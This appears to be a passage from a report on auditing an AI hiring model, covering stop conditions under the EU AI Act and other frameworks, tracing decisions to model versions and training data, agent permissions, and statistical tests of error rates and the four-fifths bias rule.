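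| 20 | Provider | On having reason to consider that the system breaks the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate | 2 December 2027 |
| 26(5) | Deployer | On having reason to consider that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Suspend use, and inform the provider or distributor and the authority | 2 December 2027 |
| 79 | Market surveillance authority | After finding that a system presenting a risk breaks the Act | Order correction, withdrawal or recall, within 15 working days at most | 2 August 2026 |

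The deployer's duty is the closest to an audit. The wording on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires only "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk, which is much less than proof. If an auditor told the employer in week two that the model seemed to be rejecting older applicants, the employer would probably have to suspend it then, without waiting for the final report. The Act does not specify how soon the system must stop after someone presses the stop button, or what error rate counts as a risk.

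The amending regulation that the European Union adopted in 2026 sets a later date, 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, though Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out that enforcement can begin in practice only once a member state has set up its authority. An authority can therefore have the power to order a withdrawal up to 16 months before most of the duties it would enforce against a hiring tool apply. The Act's original prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and further ones since 2 December 2026.

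The high-risk rules will cover a system that entered service before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. If version 4 is left unchanged, it could stay outside the rules indefinitely, which gives the software company a reason not to improve it. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. For a private employer, the auditor would need to establish when the system entered service and how much its design has changed since.

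The amendment also gives the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, more power over the systems it supervises directly, such as those built by the company that made the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can inspect premises, appoint outside auditors, order a company to comply and impose daily penalties until it does. It can also accept remedies a company offers and make them binding, which works rather like a restriction, and it may reopen the case if the company fails to carry them out.

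Technical standards might eventually supply some of the missing detail. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026, the EU had by then published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others had missed two deadlines and were still in development.

### Guidance from NIST and bank supervisors

NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) calls on organisations to assign responsibility for overriding, disengaging or deactivating a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. It also calls for a safe way to decommission systems, since other work may depend on them. Where severe harm is already occurring, it advises ceasing deployment safely until the organisation can manage the risk. The framework helps an organisation specify what action to take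 and who has the authority to take it, but leaves the organisation to decide how much risk is tolerable.

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set out verdicts close to this report's three in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which covered the models that banks use for purposes such as pricing and lending. If validation revealed significant deficiencies, a bank was to forbid the model's use or allow it only under very tight constraints until the bank had resolved them. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank was to reject the model. Tying restriction to a repair stops a bank from using it to put off a decision indefinitely.

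### Capability thresholds for frontier models

Developers of frontier models write conditions about what a model can do. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon is dangerous even if it has worked perfectly so far, and an error rate would not measure that danger.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI committed to having sufficient safeguards in place before deploying a High model. For a Critical model, it committed to having them in place during development as well. Crossing a threshold makes further controls mandatory, and the developer has to hold the model back only if those controls are missing. M-25-21 works similarly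 once an agency classes a use as high-impact.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets alert levels for its early-warning tests below the dangerous level, so that a model should not reach the dangerous level before the next round of testing. An ordinary deployer could do the same. The employer, for example, could order an extra check whenever wrongful rejections reached 4%, before they passed 5%.

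Developers set these rules themselves and can change them. OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly. This dependence on competitors makes the stop condition considerably weaker than it looks.

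Proposals before Congress in December 2026 would move the final decision to the government. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three, none of which has become law. Each would establish a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would intervene earliest, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act includes the power to block models but no binding federal safety standards, so developers would not know exactly which results could lead to a block. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. All three target frontier AI, so they probably wouldn't cover a model that only sorts job applications.

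### Four conditions for the hiring model

None of these rules sets a number for the employer's system, so the employer, the software company and the auditor agree on four conditions before the audit starts. Two are numeric and two concern controls.

| Condition | Approve | Restrict | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly rejects at most 5% of qualified applicants | Whole confidence interval at or below 5% | Interval extends to both sides of 5% | Whole interval above 5% |
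| The impact ratio is at least 0.80 | Whole interval at or above 0.80 | Interval extends to both sides of 0.80 | Whole interval below 0.80 |
| The employer can trace every decision to a model version | No exceptions in the three months | Any exception, until the employer fixes the cause | Not used |
| An operator can halt the model within 15 minutes | The operator does so in a live test | The operator fails or takes longer, until a repeat test succeeds | Not used |

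The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with a sample.

The interval matters because the same observed rate can justify different verdicts at different sample sizes. If the model had rejected 8 of 100 qualified applicants in the sample, the 95% interval would run from about 4% to 15%, and the employer would restrict the model. If it had rejected 40 of 500, again 8%, the interval would run from about 6% to 11%, and the employer would halt it. If it had rejected 10 of 500, the interval would run from about 1% to 4%, and the model would meet this condition for approval.

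This rule puts the burden of proof on the companies. If a good model has had too little testing, it gets a restriction, and they have to pay for a larger sample to lift it. That seems fair, since the applicants would otherwise bear the risk. But a company that feared a halt could ask for a small sample, knowing that a wide interval would probably lead to nothing worse than a restriction. The three parties should therefore fix the sample size along with the limits.

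Under a restriction, a recruiter must read each application before the employer sends a rejection. At three minutes each, 8,000 rejections a month would take 400 hours, the work of two or three full-time recruiters. This workload gives the employer a good reason to fix the problem quickly. It also tempts recruiters to skim, so they should record a decision before seeing the score.

One untraceable decision among 30,000 is enough to fail the traceability condition, because the gap could mean that somebody ran an unapproved version, in which case the auditor couldn't tell which test results applied to which applicants. Failing the condition leads to a restriction, which is proportionate because the gap may turn out to be a clerical error.

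The 15-minute limit is based on the volume of applications, about 14 in an average hour. If the model scores each one on arrival, a halt within 15 minutes exposes three or four more people to a faulty model, and a halt the next day exposes more than 300.

The employer can keep using a model it can't switch off quickly if it holds every rejection until a recruiter has read the application. The harm comes from the rejection email, so a slow switch does much less damage when the email is held. A system that controls machinery or drug doses should be halted if it can't be switched off quickly, because the harm could be done before anyone intervened. The hold on rejections works only if it is outside the model's control, so the auditor has to confirm that no rejection can go out without a recruiter's approval. If the employer can't meet this restriction, it has to stop using the model.

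## Tracing the architecture, versions and data

One of the four conditions for the hiring model requires the employer to trace every decision to a model version. To test this, the auditor picks one of the employer's past decisions and works backwards to everything that produced it. The auditor does this rather than take a guided tour of the system, which would be easier to arrange but would let the companies choose which parts to show.

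### Working backwards from one rejection

Suppose the auditor picks a rejection from 12 August. The employer's log shows an application number, a time, a score of 0.41, the outcome and the label "version 4". From there the auditor looks for six things:

1. The model. The label should match an entry in the software company's model registry, its catalogue of released models, which shows the exact file and who approved it.
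2. The code, both for training the model and for converting the online form into the model's inputs.
3. The settings in force on 12 August, including the one that selects the top 2,000 scores.
4. Outside components, such as software libraries and other companies' models.
5. The training data, and the labels the model learned from.
6. Anything the system looked up while scoring, such as a list of recognised qualifications.

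The auditor then runs the stored application through the archived version. If the score comes out at 0.47 instead of 0.41, some part of the record is wrong or missing. The employer selects by rank, so to reproduce the rejection, the auditor also needs the scores of the competing applications.

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) expresses the same idea as a formula. A configuration is *c* = (*k*, *d*, *f*, *θ*, *p*, *e*), where *k* is the version of the code, *d* a snapshot of the data, *f* the definitions of the model's inputs, *θ* the trained model, *p* the prompt, if there is one, and *e* the software environment. The system's behaviour, *B*(*c*), depends on all six, so anyone reproducing an old output has to know the exact state of each. For the hiring model, the auditor would also record the selection setting and whatever the system looked up, which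 the formula doesn't list separately.

Many organisations could not complete this exercise. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from Microsoft that runs from level 0, where people run scripts by hand, to level 4, where the whole process is automatic. Full traceability first appears at level 3. A company at level 2 can reproduce its training results but still releases models by hand, so it may be able to rebuild a particular version exactly but have no dependable record of when that version went live.

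The table lists what the auditor asks along the way.

| Question | Evidence required | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Which components handle an application? | A data-flow diagram, compared with network logs and suppliers' invoices | An invoice from a supplier missing from the diagram |
| Which outside models does the system use? | The version recorded with each request | The log gives only "latest" |
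| What can an agent read, change or send? | Permissions exported from the system | The agent runs under an administrator's account |
| Who approved each change? | A complete list of changes, matched to approvals | A change without an approval |
| Is the tested model the one running? | Matching fingerprints of the two files | One application gets two different scores |
| Does the software follow its specification? | The auditor's own calculation from the specification | Differences that nobody can explain |
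| Is the old version out of use? | A test request that fails, and archived records | Version 3 still returns a score |
| Where did the training data come from, and may the company use it? | Sources, licences and contracts | The hosting site and the data's creator state different licences |
| Whom does the data cover, and when? | Collection dates, and counts by age, country and occupation | Nobody knows the dates |
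| Who labelled the data, and how? | Instructions to labellers, and how often they agreed | Staff disagree about what a label means |
| What did the company alter or delete? | The scripts, with record counts before and after each step | Records disappear without a reason |
| Did test cases also appear in training? | Record identifiers for both sets | The same person is in both |
| What did the system look up while scoring? | A dated copy of what it retrieved | Only today's copy exists |

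### Checking the architecture

The architecture diagram shows a system's components and how data moves between them. A diagram drawn at launch may be out of date, so the auditor checks it against records its author didn't produce. Network logs show which computers exchange data, and invoices show whom the company pays.

In the hiring example, the diagram matches the system map the auditor drew when setting the scope, but the network logs show that the model's server also sends text to an outside company. The software company explains that it uses another developer's language model to condense long CVs before scoring them. The employer didn't know this. Applicants' personal data has been going to a third company, and every score depends partly on a model that neither the employer nor the software company controls.

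If that developer replaces its model but keeps the name, scores can change while version 4 stays the same. The auditor therefore checks whether the software company requests a specific dated version, logs which version answers and has a contractual right to be told of changes. The company could also send the same 200 old CVs every week and compare the summaries. A language model may word its answer differently each time, so the company first has to measure how much the summaries normally vary. A much larger shift would suggest that the developer had changed something.

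#### What an agent is able to do

An agent's architecture also includes its permissions. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* summarises a document from the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies say agents rely on AI models to interpret a situation, decide and act, often without continuous human involvement. These systems often combine a language model with tools, outside data, memory and planning.

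Suppose the software company adds an agent that answers applicants' questions and books interviews. It needs to read messages and write to a calendar. If the employer runs it under a recruiter's account, it can also reverse rejections and download every application. The auditor lists what the agent needs, what its account allows and what it has done in the past three months. Permission to download applications is a finding even if the agent has never used it, in which case an auditor who read only the activity log would miss it.

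Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) published guidance on AI agents in June as an addendum to the government's technical standard for AI. The DTA recommends that government agencies give AI agents only the tool access they need, with clear permissions and limits on execution, and log activity across agents and tools. In the same addendum, it requires agencies to make a human accountable for an AI agent's decisions. An auditor would have trouble checking that accountability without the recommended logs, because the accountable person might not know what the agent had done.

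Memory makes an agent's decisions harder to trace. If a recruiter once complained to the agent about graduates of a university, the agent may later offer that university's graduates worse interview slots. To explain one of those bookings, the auditor needs the agent's memory as it was when the agent made the booking. The addendum recommends making memory auditable and keeping the prompts that agents write, as well as inputs and outputs throughout the workflow.

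### Versions and approvals

Version control keeps every past state of the code, data and settings, with the time and author of each change. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists four properties to look for: nobody can alter the history, the system verifies who made each change, the organisation keeps the history for as long as it uses the software or as the rules require, and it restricts access. Git, the most widely used tool, identifies each saved change, or commit, by a hash calculated from its content, so editing an old commit would change its hash.

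The Australian Government's *Statement 7* extends version control to training data, models and hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). It also calls for recorded approvals from accountable officials, and recommends writing one commit hash into the audit log to identify the state of every element. With that hash in the hiring log, the auditor could trace a rejection to the code, data and settings behind it in one step.

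*Statement 7*, however, excludes third-party software products, which come under existing controls, from its version-management criterion. Agencies must still capture the information behind a decision, even when they use simple third-party tools. For an organisation that buys its model, as the employer does, the exclusion could exempt the most important component. An auditor would need to find out what the existing controls record.

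The Australian Government's *Statement 4* suggests logging who made each change to a live system, under what authority and why. To check the approvals, the auditor has to start from a complete list of changes, because a folder of approved requests omits any change made without approval. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) take the same approach to models. The auditor obtains an inventory from the model registry and checks it against training logs and deployment records for anything missing before picking a sample.

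A decision can be traceable even if nobody approved the change behind it. If one of the three unapproved selection settings was in force on 12 August, the auditor can still explain exactly how the rejection came about. That decision meets the traceability condition, and the missing approval is a separate finding about access and change control.

### Whether the tested model is the one running

A good test result is of little use if the employer is running a different model. The simplest check compares hashes of the whole model file. A hash works as a fingerprint because changing even one character of the file changes the hash. The testers record the hash of the file they tested, and the auditor then watches an administrator calculate the hash of the file on the live server. The Cloud Security Alliance also has auditors verify that model files carry a digital signature, which shows who released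 them, and that the company validates them before deployment.

Matching fingerprints prove that the files are the same, but the live system may still feed the model different inputs. For example, the test software might leave a missing employment date blank while the live software turns it into zero. The auditor can check for this by sending 200 stored applications through the live system and comparing the scores with those from the test. If all 200 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of similar applications would get a different score. The employer has to exclude these duplicates from selection, or they could take interview places from real applicants.

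Some suppliers provide a model only over the internet, so the auditor can't examine the model file. Comparing outputs can show that two models differ but can't prove they are identical. A supplier could also direct an auditor's account to a better model than its customers get. To guard against this, the auditor can submit the test cases through the employer's ordinary account, mixed in with the day's applications.

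#### Comparing the software with its specification

The right version may still contain a mistake. To look for one, the auditor writes a separate program from the published specification, without consulting the company's code, and runs the same cases through both. This can expose coding errors like those the OxRec audit found. It works best where the specification is exact, as with a formula whose weights are public. An auditor can't recalculate a large neural network's outputs from a written specification, but can still check the rules around the network.

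Suppose the hiring model's specification counts part-time work by the months a person was employed. The auditor checks 1,000 applications and finds 70 where the company's figure for experience doesn't match the specification, all from people who have worked part-time. The company's code counts hours, so somebody who worked half-time for six years gets credit for three. Checking fingerprints would not reveal this, because version 4 has contained the mistake since its release.

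### Retiring a version

When the employer replaced version 3, it had to keep enough of the old model to explain past decisions while making sure that nothing could still use it. The auditor checks this by sending version 3 a request, which should fail, and by looking for accounts and scheduled jobs that still refer to it. For instance, the department that uses the scores for promotions might still be connected to version 3 because nobody told them about the change.

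Australia's technical standard requires agencies to disable a retired system's dedicated computing resources and retain its compliance records. In an addendum, the government warns that agents may keep their access and act in unintended ways if an agency does not shut them down properly. It also tells agencies to remove or repurpose the logs unique to each agent. An agency that did this before archiving the logs would destroy the evidence for the agent's decisions. Likewise, if an applicant rejected by version 3 complains six months later, the hiring company will need the old model file, code and settings to answer.

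### Following the data

Data lineage is the record of where data came from, what was done to it and which model versions used it. Suppose the software company trained version 4 on 400,000 applications that 12 other employers received between 2019 and 2023. The auditor first asks whether those employers had the right to pass the applications on. An auditor should look for the terms set by whoever created the data, because published licences are unreliable. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence over 70% of the time, with error rates above 50%.

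The dates and the population show whether the people in the training data resemble those the model now evaluates. If the 12 employers mostly recruited recent graduates, the data contains few applicants over 50. Auditors need to examine the labels at least as closely. The software company may label its training examples "qualified" and "unqualified", but if "qualified" means that a recruiter invited the person to interview, the model has learned to reproduce recruiters' decisions, including their mistakes, and has learned nothing directly about who did the job well.

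The company will also have altered the data. Suppose it deleted 30,000 applications that lacked a graduation date. Many of these could have come from older applicants, or from people who never went to university. If the company filled in the missing dates instead, the auditor needs to know how. Such decisions belong in a datasheet, a structured format Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2021 for describing datasets. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, a datasheet covers why someone made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, processed and labelled it, what it is for, and who distributes and maintains it. Without one, a later user would have to work out the reasons for each alteration from the lineage record, which shows only the steps.

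#### Training data and test data

A company has to test a model on cases that were not in its training data, because a model can do well on familiar examples without having learned anything general. The software company's model matched recruiters on 90% of 5,000 old applications, or 4,500. Suppose the auditor compares the record identifiers and discovers that 1,000 of the 5,000 were also in the training data. If the model matched the recruiters on 98% of those, or 980, then it matched them on 3,520 of the 4,000 applications it had not seen before, which is only 88%.

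Comparing identifiers won't reveal every overlap between the training and test data. One person may have applied to three of the 12 employers with nearly the same CV, and the company may have put two copies in the training data and one in the test data. The auditor should look for near-duplicates and ask whether the company kept each person's applications together when it divided the data.

Australia's standard requires agencies to separate training data from test data and to measure how representative the data is. It recommends but does not require mapping the data supply chain and defining a labelling process. Those priorities would be questionable for the hiring model, since separating the training and test data doesn't help much if the labels in both reflect the same recruiters' prejudices.

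#### Data retrieved while the system runs

Some data enters the system after training. The hiring model looks up professional qualifications in a list that the software company updates every month. If a nursing qualification was missing from the August list and the company added it in September, a nurse with that qualification who was rejected in August would get a better score in a rerun today. The company needs to keep a dated copy of the list, or at least of the entry the model used. Systems that search documents or websites before answering have the same problem with every page they read.

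### How complete the documentation is

Studies of public models and datasets suggest that an auditor should expect large gaps in documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. It found that 99.6% had a model card, a document describing the model, but that the cards varied greatly in quality.

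*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automated tool to produce an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's parts and sources, for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The lists gave a licence for 73% of the models, datasets for 39% and technical limitations for 17%. Nearly all had an entry under "description", so a check that counted filled-in fields would have passed them, but only 211 of those entries (0.2%) contained meaningful information.

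Some of these gaps may be errors by the tool. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe because model cards commonly have a section for it. The figure for datasets is more credible because it varies as one would expect, with datasets listed for 65% of the models that had a cited research paper and 35% of the rest.

Papers that introduce datasets do better. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) compared 602 of them with the 30 fields of Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets. On average, the papers documented 19.2 fields, or 64%. More than 90% discussed the dataset's limitations and uses. Three details each appeared in fewer than 25% of the papers: the collection dates, what data was missing, and how the creators had filled it in. People checked the results for only 102 of the papers, and a language model produced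 the rest. The study also counted only what appeared in the paper, so some of the missing details may be on a web page. Even so, the fields most often missing include several that an auditor of the hiring model would need most.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five documents to assess, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Their transparency scores ranged from 33% to 93%. The lowest score went to a Microsoft document that followed a similar structure but didn't claim to be the required summary.

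Disclosure improved as enforcement approached. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that Google, Anthropic and Mistral had published summaries, although the researchers found the pages almost by accident. The running count in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since reached 80. The law calls for a broad summary rather than a technically detailed one, so even a perfect summary would not let an auditor trace a particular decision to its data.

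### When a supplier won't disclose its training data

A supplier may have good reasons to refuse, such as privacy or trade secrets, and the auditor can then ask for less than a full copy. Gomez and colleagues list several arrangements for sensitive information, including access levels that vary by person, time limits, and a "clean room", a controlled environment for examining it. The auditor could also write a query for the software company to run, such as a count of training applications by year, age group and outcome. The company could falsify the answer, but that is riskier if it hands over a fingerprint of the dataset at the same time, because a regulator who later obtained the data could confirm that it was the same dataset and repeat the query.

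The auditor can answer some questions without seeing the training data. If the software company finished version 4 in June, applications that arrived in July cannot have been in its training data. Testing on those applications avoids overlap, except for people who had applied somewhere before. Tests on the employer's own applicants can also show whether the model works badly for people over 50. They can't show whether the cause is a shortage of older applicants in the training data or biased labels, which the software company would need to know to repair the model.

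EU regulators can demand more than an auditor can. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

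The software company, which builds on another developer's language model, has its own channel for complaining if the developer's technical documentation falls short, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. These powers apply to the language model that condenses the CVs, but not to the software company's own scoring model unless that also counts as general-purpose. An investigation could easily outlast the audit, so the auditor would still have to record the criteria about that training data as undetermined. The employer could then ask the software company to switch to a supplier that discloses more, or to stop condensing CVs.

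### What 47 traced decisions out of 50 show

The employer's model made 30,000 decisions in July, August and September. The auditor confirms that the log contains all of them, then picks 50 at random and traces each one. For 47, the auditor finds every item, and the archived model reproduces the recorded score. Two decisions from August have no version label. Another is labeled "4b", which isn't in the software company's registry.

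The auditor has traced 94% of the sample, but the share among all 30,000 decisions could be quite different, because another 50 would probably have given a different result. The highest plausible failure rate is about 16.5%. If untraceable decisions were any more common than that, a sample of 50 would have less than a 2.5% chance of containing three or fewer. The lowest plausible rate is about 1.3%, at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of finding three or more. So the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the employer can trace between 83% and 99% of the quarter's decisions. The best estimate is that 1,800 are untraceable, but the number could be as low as 380 or as high as 5,000.

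That statement covers only those three months, and it doesn't show whether the 47 traced decisions were right or the three untraceable ones were wrong.

The traceability condition allows no exceptions, so the three failures lead to a restriction however wide the range is. Even if the auditor had traced all 50 decisions in the sample, up to about 6% of all decisions, or roughly 1,700, could still have been untraceable. Only a check of every decision could show that the employer met the condition.

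Part of that check is easy to automate with a query on all 30,000 decisions for labels that are missing or don't match the registry. The query returns 1,300 decisions without a label, all from four days in August after somebody restarted the server with logging partly switched off, and 400 labelled "4b", which isn't in the registry. The total of 1,700 is close to the estimate from the sample. The other 28,300 have labels that match the registry, but some could still be the wrong label for the decision. All 47 of these that the auditor traced in full were correct, so the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the 28,300 have a wrong label or some other gap.

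The employer may be able to recover some of the missing links. Version 4b was a trial model that an engineer put into use for just over a day. If the engineer kept the file, the software company can add it to the registry and check that it reproduces the 400 scores. For the four days in August, the employer can run the 1,300 applications through version 4 again. If every score matches, version 4 almost certainly made those decisions. If some don't, the employer won't know what rejected those applicants, and recruiters should reread their applications.

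## Testing performance and bias

Tracing a rejection to version 4 doesn't show whether version 4 was right to reject the applicant. To find out, the auditor compares the model's decisions with the correct answers for a set of real applications. The employer and the auditor must first decide which mistakes to count, because decisions that look excellent by one measure can look unacceptable by another.

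### Choosing a measure that matches the harm

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the most familiar measure but a poor one for hiring. Only 1,500 of a month's 10,000 applicants are qualified, so a model that rejected everybody would be 85% accurate. The worst harm here is rejecting a qualified person, so the employer's stop condition is based on the share of qualified applicants the model rejects.

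Suppose the model wrongly rejects 60 of the 1,500 qualified applicants in a month. It still fills 2,000 interview places, so 1,440 go to qualified applicants and 560 to unqualified ones.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions ÷ all decisions | 9,380 ÷ 10,000 = 93.8% |
| False rejection rate | Qualified applicants rejected ÷ all qualified applicants | 60 ÷ 1,500 = 4.0% |
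| False selection rate | Unqualified applicants selected ÷ all unqualified applicants | 560 ÷ 8,500 = 6.6% |
| Precision | Qualified applicants selected ÷ all applicants selected | 1,440 ÷ 2,000 = 72% |
| Selection rate | Applicants selected ÷ all applicants | 2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 20% |

Researchers usually call a wrongful rejection a false negative and a wrongful selection a false positive, where "positive" means whatever the system is meant to identify. The hiring model is meant to identify qualified people, so a false negative hurts the applicant. The American tool COMPAS is meant to identify people who will reoffend, so a false positive hurts the defendant. An audit report is easier to follow if it names each error by what happened to the person.

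Calibration concerns scores rather than decisions. A model is calibrated if P(qualified | score = *s*) = *s*, so that about 30 of every 100 applicants who score 0.30 are qualified. The employer only ranks people by score, so the scores don't need to be true probabilities, but applicants with the same score need to be equally likely to be qualified, whatever group they belong to. If 30% of younger applicants with a certain score were qualified, compared with 45% of applicants over 50 with the same score, the model would be underrating the older applicants.

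### Building a test set from real use

The auditor draws the test cases at random from the quarter's 30,000 applications, including those the model rejected. The employer's interview records would be easier to use, but they cover only people the model selected. They could reveal unqualified people it selected, but never qualified people it rejected. The bias audit rules from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023) also favour data from real use. According to the National Law Review, an audit must generally use data from the employer's own history with the tool, unless there isn't enough of it.

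The stop condition requires two recruiters to reread each application. Since 15% of applicants are qualified, they have to reread about 6,700 applications to find 1,000 qualified people. If each recruiter spends three minutes on an application, that takes roughly 670 hours combined. The auditor should also report how often the two recruiters disagreed. If they disagreed about one application in ten, some of the model's apparent errors are probably the recruiters' mistakes.

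#### When the right answer arrives late

The recruiters' judgement is a substitute for what the employer wants to know, which is who would do the job well. Vadlamani and colleagues list delayed and unavailable answers among the difficulties of auditing deployed systems, and hiring has both. Someone who applies in August might not have a first performance review until April, and the employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed.

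The auditor can use the recruiters' judgement now and check later whether the people they called qualified did better in the job. To learn about rejected applicants, the employer could interview some of them anyway. A random 100 would include, on average, less than one qualified person, because only 60 of the 8,000 people rejected in the month were qualified. Interviewing 100 people who scored just below the cut-off would probably find more, but the result would apply only to people near the cut-off.

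#### Comparing the model with the process it replaced

The employer can't tell from the 5% limit whether manual screening would be better. To find out, it has a separate group of recruiters screen the same applications at their usual speed, using the process that was in place before the model. Suppose that, among the 1,000 qualified applicants, the model wrongly rejects 40 and the recruiters wrongly reject 60, with 25 people on both lists. The comparison depends on the 50 applicants rejected by only one method, 15 by the model and 35 by the recruiters. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

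That is good evidence that the model makes fewer of these mistakes than the old process. It doesn't show that the model meets the 5% limit, but it does suggest that if the employer returned to manual screening at the old speed, more qualified people could miss out on an interview.

### What 40 errors in 1,000 show

The model's 40 errors among 1,000 qualified applicants give a false rejection rate of 4.0%, which is below the limit. Another 1,000 applicants would probably give a slightly different rate. The Wilson formula gives a confidence interval for the true rate:

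(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.04 and *n* = 1,000, the interval runs from about 3.0% to 5.4%. True rates above and below 5% are both plausible, so the auditor can't report that the model meets the limit or that it breaks it. In this case, the agreed condition requires a restriction.

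The model would have passed with 36 errors. If its error rate stayed at 4.0%, the test set would need about 1,825 qualified applicants for the whole interval to fall below 5%, which would mean rereading about 5,500 more applications. Recruiters can supply some of this evidence under the restriction, because they must read every application the model would reject and can record whom they would have invited. But one reader's opinion is weaker evidence than agreement between two.

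The interval allows only for luck in choosing the sample, and not for an incomplete log or the recruiters' own mistakes.

#### When a test finds no failures

If each of *n* independent tests has a chance *p* of failing, the chance that they all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The same rule gives the 0.6% bound for the 500 paired résumés in which changing the name did not affect the result.

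Ruling out rare failures takes a lot of testing. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 decisions, the auditor would need about 30,000 tests with no failures, which is as many decisions as the employer makes in a quarter. The tests also have to be independent, and sending one CV 300 times under different names mostly shows how the system treats that CV.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

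Auditors can compare selection rates using only each applicant's group and outcome, but they need to know the correct decisions to measure errors. The impact ratio divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) and other federal agencies adopted guidelines that generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group.

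The employer in the example doesn't ask applicants their sex, so the auditor sends them a voluntary survey, which 200 men and 200 women answer. The model had selected 60 of the men (30%) and 45 of the women (22.5%). The impact ratio is 22.5 ÷ 30 = 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

If the model really selected men and women at the same rate, samples of this size would still show a gap at least this large about 9% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.09). The difference is not statistically significant by the usual 5% standard. The p-value doesn't imply a 91% chance that the model is biased, and the lack of significance doesn't show that the model is fair. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.54 to 1.05, so the result is compatible with a severe disadvantage for women and with none. Moving two interview places from men to women would have raised the ratio to 0.81.

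EEOC's *Questions & Answers* explains that the agencies relied mainly on the ratio because a significance test on a small sample will often miss even a large real difference. But the agencies don't presume adverse impact when the numbers are so small that chance is a likely explanation, such as when one different hire would reverse which group did better. Here eight places would have to move from one group to the other, so the auditor shouldn't dismiss the gap. The survey supports further investigation, and because the interval includes values above and below 0.80, the employer's condition calls for a restriction.

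A larger sample would help, but the size needed depends on what the auditor wants to prove. If the two rates stayed the same, about 265 people in each group would make the gap statistically significant. Showing that the ratio is below 0.80 would take about 5,300 in each, because 0.75 is so close to that limit. Additional survey replies might also be skewed in the same way as the existing ones. The model had selected 26% of the people who replied but only 20% of all applicants, so people who got an interview were probably more willing to reply.

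#### What passing or failing the rule means

A ratio of selection rates above 0.80 can hide a serious difference when a procedure lets most people through. In the EEOC's example, a check of arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94. But Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies would treat this as adverse impact because the figures come from a large national sample. An auditor should compare rejection rates as well.

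Failing the rule doesn't settle whether an employer has discriminated. Under the guidelines, employers can defend a procedure by showing that it is valid, for example because scores predict job performance. The employer uses its model to rank people, and evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify ranking. Under the guidelines, employers should also look for alternatives that work substantially as well with less adverse impact. The employer could test whether inviting 2,400 people instead of 2,000 narrows the gap.

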